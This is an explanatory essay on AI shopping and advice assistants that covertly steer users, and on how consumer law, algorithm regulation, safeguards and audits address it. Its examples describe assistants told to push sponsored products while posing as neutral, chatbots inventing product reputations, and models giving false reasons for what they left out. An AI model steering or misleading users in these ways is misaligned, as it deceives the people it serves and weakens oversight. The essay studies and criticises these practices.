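The FTC's main recent case on deceptive design was against Amazon. Ariobumi's *From Nudge to Hypernudge* describes how the agency sued in June 2023, alleging that Amazon had steered people into Prime subscriptions and made them hard to cancel. The FTC relied on Section 5 and on a law that requires online sellers to disclose a subscription's terms, get consent and provide a simple way to cancel. Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in September 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, or about $43 each, and to give shoppers a clear button for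 declining Prime.

That case concerned web pages that investigators could save and compare. Ariobumi doubts that case-by-case enforcement can keep up with systems that constantly change how they influence people. In a case about a chatbot, the operator's instructions and logs are likely to be better evidence than screenshots.

The FTC has given some indication of how Section 5 applies to chatbots. In 2023 Michael Atleson, an FTC attorney, wrote on the agency's blog that people should know if an AI system's answer is steering them to a product because of a commercial relationship. Such posts don't bind the agency or the courts. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and make money from chatbots that act as companions, but such an inquiry isn't an accusation.

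State laws on chatbots mostly deal with more serious or more specific dangers:

- California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to an AI. Legislators dropped an earlier provision against unpredictable rewards that keep people engaged.
- Texas bans AI systems that someone has developed or deployed with the intention of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime.
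- Utah forbids mental health chatbots to advertise a product in conversation unless they clearly identify the advert and disclose who is behind it.
- Washington's HB 2225 (2026) deals with manipulation more directly. It targets techniques that keep minors emotionally attached to a companion chatbot, such as making them feel guilty for leaving.

An older California law forbids using a bot to sell something while misleading people into thinking the bot is human. None of these laws would require an ordinary shopping assistant to rank products fairly.

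### China

China regulates recommendation algorithms more directly than either the EU or the United States. Rules in force since March 2022 require providers to tell users that an algorithm is making recommendations and to explain its basic principles and purpose. Users must be able to switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics and to delete the labels the system uses to describe them. Providers may not design algorithms that lead people into addiction or excessive spending, or use algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits. They also may not manipulate search rankings to influence public opinion.

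The right to switch off personalisation gives people an option that a warning doesn't, although someone who uses it may still see a ranking that favours sponsors. Fines under these rules are light, at up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), though other Chinese laws allow larger ones.

China's rules on human-like AI services, first published as a draft in December 2025, cover chatbots that imitate a personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft banned providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions. It also banned them from making it a design goal to replace users' social contacts or control their minds, and required them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

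The phrase "unreasonable decisions" could cover far smaller harms than the AI Act does. It also gives officials a lot of discretion, because they have to judge the decision itself as well as how the chatbot influenced it. Both sets of rules require providers to keep content in line with the state's political values, so they protect people from steering by companies more than from steering by the government.

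### An assistant that sells sponsored books

Suppose an online bookseller offers a shopping assistant. Publishers pay to have certain books promoted, and the bookseller tells the assistant to recommend these while sounding neutral. The assistant says nothing false, but it describes the sponsored books warmly and adds caveats to the others. All the books cost the same, and the sponsored ones are about as good as the rest. The table compares this assistant with one that labels the books "Sponsored" but otherwise uses the same pitch.

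| Rule | Sponsorship hidden | Sponsorship labelled, same pitch |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Not banned | Not banned |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Banned | Banned only if the pitch is unfair in some other way |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Probably doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Would probably be banned | Could be banned |
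| FTC Act, deception | Probably banned | Banned only if the pitch is misleading overall |
| FTC Act, unfairness | Probably not banned | Probably not banned |

The hidden version may meet every condition in the AI Act except significant harm. The assistant uses a deceptive technique, and the results of the book experiment suggest that it would change many customers' choices. But someone who pays the same price for an equally good book hasn't been significantly harmed. Article 5(1)(b) requires the assistant to exploit a vulnerability, such as a customer's age, and even if it did, the harm would be too small.

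European consumer law covers the same conduct because it doesn't require a loss. The assistant hides the commercial purpose of its advice, which is a misleading omission if it is likely to affect what people buy. This omission probably also breaks the blacklist's rule on paid rankings. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence given to products, whatever technology the trader uses, which weakens any argument by the bookseller that a chatbot's reply isn't a list of search results.

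The Digital Services Act adds little. Its Article 25 applies only to online platforms, and a bookseller's shop isn't one if it sells only its own stock. A marketplace for other sellers is a platform, but Article 25 excludes practices the directive already covers, including this steering. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions doesn't apply because customers choose their own books, although other parts of the GDPR would limit how the assistant could use their personal data.

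In the United States, the FTC would have a good case for deception, since most people would want to know that a publisher had paid for a recommendation. It has treated adverts disguised as independent content as deceptive for decades. An unfairness case would be weaker because the FTC would have difficulty showing substantial injury, even across millions of customers, if nobody paid more or got a worse book. None of the state chatbot laws above seems to apply. States also have general consumer protection laws, many of them similar to Section 5.

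A label removes most of the legal problem, although labels did little to change what people chose in the book experiment. A regulator would then have to show that the pitch itself misleads people. That would be easy if the assistant invented a book's reputation, as many of the chatbots in the experiment did, but much harder if it only added true caveats to the other books. Similarly, Zac and Gal argue that consumer law has traditionally focused on false claims, omissions and recognisable advertising, while shopping chatbots in general steer people through what they show and how they describe it.

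Zac and Gal think regulators can use existing law against such steering, but also want regulators to consider "fiduciary-like" duties for AI intermediaries. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put the client's interests first. Under such a duty, even the labelled assistant would break the law if it talked a customer out of the book that suited her best. Courts would need a way to decide which product suited a customer best, which is easier for phone plans than for novels.

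### Should the AI Act cover smaller harms?

Critics dislike the AI Act's threshold because, as the book case shows, a company can deliberately distort millions of decisions and remain outside the ban if no individual loses much. In 2021 the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made a similar criticism of the Act's first draft, arguing that harm can build up without any single event being serious enough to count. That draft covered only physical and psychological harm. The final version also covers other kinds of harm, but the harm must be "significant".

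Small individual losses can add up to a large total. Domínguez de Olazábal cites the Commission's estimate that the Digital Fairness Act could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of their lost time. That is about €30 a year for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people. Few people would call a €30 loss significant, and even fewer would go to court over it.

Defenders reply that a lower threshold would forbid ordinary marketing. Shops play slow music so that customers stay longer, and restaurants list an expensive wine to make the next one look reasonable. Much of this works without people noticing, and companies now use AI in much of their advertising. The Act's preamble therefore says that common and legitimate commercial practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Under a lower threshold, a company could face a fine of 7% of worldwide turnover,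 a severe punishment for using AI to choose the most appealing photograph of food.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because the Act's other conditions would still apply. Even without the harm threshold, a regulator would have to show that a manipulative or deceptive technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision. A tempting photograph of a real pizza would be unlikely to meet that test. The EU has also banned practices that materially distort consumers' decisions since 2005, without requiring significant harm, and ordinary marketing is still legal.

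The critics' case also has a weakness, because a regulator could argue that many small losses add up to a significant one. The ban on manipulation refers to harm to a "group of persons", and according to the preamble, harm can accumulate over time. It is uncertain whether courts would accept this argument for millions of customers who share only an AI assistant.

A better defence of the threshold is that the AI Act can reserve the heaviest penalties for the worst cases and leave the rest to consumer law, which allows smaller fines and a closer look at the facts. This division seems sensible for shopping, especially if the Digital Fairness Act passes in roughly its present form.

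Consumer law doesn't work as well outside shopping, because it only covers traders who are promoting or selling something. Suppose a chatbot slants its voting advice towards one party without anyone paying for it. The voter hasn't bought anything, and the EU's rules on political advertising are mainly about paid messages. It is also hard to say what significant harm a person suffers by voting for a different party, even if the same advice changes the result of an election. Lawmakers could close this gap by banning certain methods of influence whatever their outcome. They would then need a definition of manipulation precise enough for a court to tell slanted advice from an honest opinion.

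## Safeguards built into AI systems

Most laws apply only after someone has been steered and a regulator has found out. Developers and operators can also build assistants with less ability or less reason to steer people. Researchers have proposed many such safeguards but tested few on real users.

### Keeping advice separate from promotion

The phone assistant undersells the $18 plan because its operator has told it to favour the larger carrier. The most direct safeguard is to keep the operator's commercial preferences away from the part of the system that gives advice. One component would receive the customer's request and the full list of plans, without any data on commissions, and write the recommendation. Another would then choose an advert and show it in a marked box beside the answer. Because the first component couldn't identify the sponsor, it couldn't deliberately slant its descriptions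 or shortlist in the sponsor's favour.

The book experiment offers some indirect support. When the chatbot put sponsored books first but was not instructed to promote them, Salvi and colleagues found almost no difference in the language it used for sponsored and other books, and few extra people chose the sponsored ones. However, that chatbot was also instructed to describe every book neutrally. Salvi and colleagues recommend separating recommendations from commercial aims, but say that researchers still need to test this.

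Models can stay neutral when the task is narrow. *Methods · experimental economics × LLM agents* describes a chatbot that explained the rules of an experiment without advising participants what to choose. At the best setting, each type of error, including hints about the better option, appeared in about 1% of replies or fewer. A larger model cut rule-breaking replies by roughly 70%, but extra reasoning steps didn't help. Staying neutral is harder when recommending a phone plan, because the assistant has to favour some option.

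Separation can also fail if the database contains only partner carriers or the operator trains the adviser on commissions, even if nobody tells the adviser who paid. An auditor could look for leaks by repeating the same conversations and changing only which carrier pays. The recommendations should stay the same. But a model that learned to favour a carrier during training would pass this test, because it would favour that carrier no matter who paid.

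Another approach lets a model argue for a position but limits how it can do so. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. That instruction would probably help the phone customer less, because the assistant can sell the $35 plan using only true statements, while it is hard to defend a conspiracy theory without saying something false.

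### Randomising the order

People and AI agents both tend to favour options in certain positions. Researchers often deal with this by shuffling the options, as *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) did in a study of people's views on which COVID-19 patients should have priority. An online shop could likewise shuffle similar products for every visit. Position would still affect individual choices, but no seller would consistently benefit.

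Shuffling a whole list of phone plans would often put the best one far down, so it makes sense only for plans that are about equally good. It also doesn't correct biased descriptions or add missing plans.

Random order can also help an operator steer people. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) models an assistant that has information about what it earns from each option but not about how much the user values it. The user doesn't know the options. Each question divides the remaining options into groups, and the user picks the group that seems best on average, until one option is left. For example, the assistant might ask, "Do you want this plan, or something else?"

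Suppose the operator earns $100 from plan A or B but only $10 from plan C. A customer values A at 0, B at 6 and C at 10. If the assistant offers A first, the customer compares it with an average of 8 for the other two, turns it down and then picks C over B, so the operator earns $10. If the assistant offers B first, she compares 6 with an average of 5 for A and C, so she takes B and the operator earns $100.

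For a customer who values A at 6 and B at 0, offering A first is more profitable. The operator can't tell the two customers apart, so any fixed order might earn it only $10. Tossing a coin to decide which plan to offer first, A or B, earns it $55 on average from either customer. Plan C is best for both customers, but half the time each ends up with a plan they value at 6.

Banchio and colleagues prove that a randomised series of recommendations gives the platform the best worst-case guarantee. With *n* options, the platform can expect to earn at least 1/(*n* − 1) of what it would earn if it knew the user's preferences. For forty phone plans that is only 1/39, or less than 3%, so the guarantee is weak.

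In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio argues that these results bear on demands for full algorithmic transparency, because a fully predictable algorithm is "systematically fragile". In the model, however, fragility means that the platform may fail to achieve its aim. Users may want it to succeed if the aim is to promote safety or a balanced range of sources, but if the aim is to earn commissions, they are often better off when it fails.

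### Showing what was left out

The same model gives a better reason to tell people about missing options. When Banchio and colleagues let the platform hide options, its best strategy was to show only its most profitable option if users took the list at face value. But it did best by hiding nothing if users could tell how good the hidden options were on average and would leave if those were better.

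An assistant could therefore report what it left out and why. For the phone customer, it might say that it found 40 plans and removed 37, nine for poor coverage at her address and 28 for other reasons, and that the cheapest plan it removed costs $18. She could then see that one of the removed plans deserved a closer look without reading about all of them.

Such a report can't include plans that the assistant never found. A language model may also explain an omission with a plausible reason that isn't the real one. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, stress that an explanation helps hold a system accountable only if it accurately reflects what the system did. Having ordinary software compile the report from a record of each filtering step would be safer than asking the model why it left something out.

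There is little direct evidence on whether these reports would change people's choices. The test in which customers asked for a full table of flights comes closest, but it measured models' recommendations rather than people's choices.

### Asking when values conflict

An AI agent that makes decisions for someone could stop and ask whenever the right choice depends on what that person values. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) proposes this kind of design for AI in virtual and augmented reality. In one example, an AI system drafts a queue of aircraft for an air traffic control manager, flags conflicts for the manager to handle, and lets the manager reverse any clearance before it goes out. In another, a calendar asks people to confirm before they schedule something on a rest day. *Self++* is a design proposal, so it doesn't show how well such questions work.

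The agent has to decide which questions are worth asking. Suppose it is about to choose the $18 plan but thinks there is a 30% chance that unlimited data is worth $20 a month to the customer. The $35 plan costs $17 more, so in that case the cheaper plan would leave her $3 a month worse off, or $72 over two years. The expected loss from not asking is 30% of $72, or about $22, which easily justifies one short question. It would not be worth asking which day of the month she would like her bill.

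If an agent asks for approval too often, people may start to approve everything without reading it. The wording of the request can also affect their choice. "Shall I go ahead with the unlimited plan?" makes it easiest to say yes, while "Is unlimited data worth $17 a month more to you?" lets the user see the extra cost.

Jenkins and colleagues point out that people can oversee a system only if they understand the situation and have the power to intervene. Someone who sees only the final result may miss an earlier mistake, and the agent's confident account may discourage them from looking for one. Confirmation therefore works better when it comes with a report of what the agent left out.

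Chatbots could also slow down political advice by asking questions. Fortune (2025) describes an MIT study of 16 million chatbot answers about an election, which found that models can be sensitive to steering. Cen, one of the researchers, suggests that chatbots start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation develop from there, because "there is value in allowing for frictions and slowing things down".

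### Training people's own judgement

In 2017 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff contrasted nudging with "boosting", which means improving people's ability to make their own decisions. For example, someone who has learned to ask "half of what?" is better protected against adverts claiming that a medicine halves a risk. Boosting is difficult to do covertly because people have to take part in it. The effects of a boost should also last after the help ends, whereas people may return to their old behaviour when a nudge is removed.

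An assistant could teach the phone customer to compare the total cost of contracts. Over two years, the $35 plan costs $840 and the $18 plan costs $432, a difference that is harder to overlook than a difference in the price per day. Piumsomboon suggests such help should fade as the user becomes more capable. Koralus's questioning agents have a similar aim, though they are meant to help people reach their own answers rather than teach a particular skill.

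The experiment that gave students hints instead of answers didn't test whether they could resist steering. Expertise may not be enough to resist it, since a malicious AI misled physicians. Knowing how to compare contracts doesn't help customers with a contract they never see. Boosting seems most promising for decisions that people face often and can improve with a simple rule. However, a company that earns money each time someone asks for advice has little reason to help its customers need less advice.

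### What developers promise

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, and by May it had announced plans to extend the test to eight more countries. In *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026), the Romanian edition of its announcement, the company promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that adverts are "always clearly labeled as sponsored and visually separated from the organic answer". The promised separation works in only one direction, because the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats help determine which adverts appear.

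Anyone can check the labels, and researchers could also partly test the answers. Under the advertising policy, free users can turn off adverts in return for fewer messages a day, so researchers could put the same questions to accounts with and without adverts. A consistent difference would be evidence against OpenAI's promise. Finding no difference would be less informative, because a model that had learned to favour advertisers could have produced both sets of answers.

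In March, OpenAI reported that the test had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". This is weak evidence that the answers are independent, because people in several experiments were satisfied with advisors that steered them.

In *Ads are coming to ChatGPT*, Reece (2026) quotes another OpenAI promise, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", but expects that a company earning money from adverts will find it hard not to want more of them. Outsiders can hardly check this promise without knowing how OpenAI trains its models and decides which versions to release. Such commitments can also change. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024 called the combination of adverts and AI "uniquely unsettling".

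OpenAI also publishes rules for how its models should behave. In the *Model Spec* (2025), the company promises not to allow their use for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for "undermining human autonomy". Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that operators may not make a model pose as neutral while it secretly pushes an agenda, and that operators who break OpenAI's policies can lose access. But OpenAI says that users and operators can override most of the Model Spec's guidelines. Outsiders can read the rules and test the models, but they can't see which operators break the rules or how often OpenAI acts against them.

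Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models tells them to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. It lets operators restrict what Claude does but not turn it against its users. Claude 4.5 Opus still sometimes recommended the sponsored flight in the flight-booking experiment, so published rules are not a reliable guide to behaviour.

Google DeepMind monitors manipulation as a potentially severe risk, and in September 2025 it added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the 2026 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", reasonably resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company calls the threshold "exploratory".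 Before releasing a model that had reached it, the company would have to add safeguards and write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, for an internal body to review.

The 2026 version also introduced lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and the risk that a model undermines human control, but not manipulation. The manipulation threshold concerns people who misuse a model, so it isn't designed to cover cases where a company's own assistant favours its sponsors. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, Google DeepMind may consider whether other companies' models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, which could make a release easier to justify.

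Outsiders can check some of this work. Google DeepMind has released the materials from its manipulation experiments so that others can repeat them, as King announced. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on independent external testing for harmful manipulation. In separate tests, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to persuade people on extreme topics such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. The tests measured whether the models would try to persuade people, not whether they succeeded, and newer models may behave differently.

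Google DeepMind still decides for itself whether a model has reached the threshold. It aims to inform governments only if a model has reached it and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* concludes that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

### What an auditor would need

The UK's AI Security Institute has run dozens of studies of AI influence with over 80,000 participants, according to its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). Testing like this can show how persuasive a model is, but not what a particular operator has done with it, such as telling a phone assistant to favour a carrier.

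An outside auditor could pose as a customer, but would need many conversations. Suppose an honest assistant would recommend the $35 plan to 25% of one type of customer, and the operator's instructions raise this to 30%. By a standard statistical calculation, detecting that difference reliably takes about 1,250 conversations with each version of the assistant. Checking fifty types of customer would take 125,000. The MIT election study shows that researchers can collect far more answers than that, but without an honest version for comparison, the auditor could not tell whether the $35 plan really does suit 30% of these customers.

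The operator could solve this problem by giving the auditor a test copy of the assistant in which the auditor can change the instructions and the sponsors. A thorough audit would also need:

- every version of the operator's instructions, with the dates when it was in use
- the measures that the operator used to train the system or choose between versions
- records of which options the system found and removed
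- a sample of real conversations, because test customers may not behave like real ones

A single company may not have all of this. Jenkins and colleagues, who report on a workshop of 30 experts in March 2026, point out that an AI agent may combine a model from one company with tools, databases and other agents from several others. The person responsible for overseeing the agent may need logs that another company holds.

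Those logs can also contain private details about matters such as health problems and money worries. Jenkins and colleagues suggest giving different people access to different parts of the records. An auditor checking a phone assistant might see which plans it compared and the text of its recommendation, but not the customer's name or her unrelated conversations.

They also suggest cryptographic checks that records are intact. For example, an operator could publish a short code computed from the assistant's instructions every time it changed them. If it later gave an auditor altered instructions, the code wouldn't match. The code couldn't prove that the assistant had used those instructions, so the auditor would also need logs that the operator couldn't secretly rewrite, perhaps because the company supplying the model kept its own copy.
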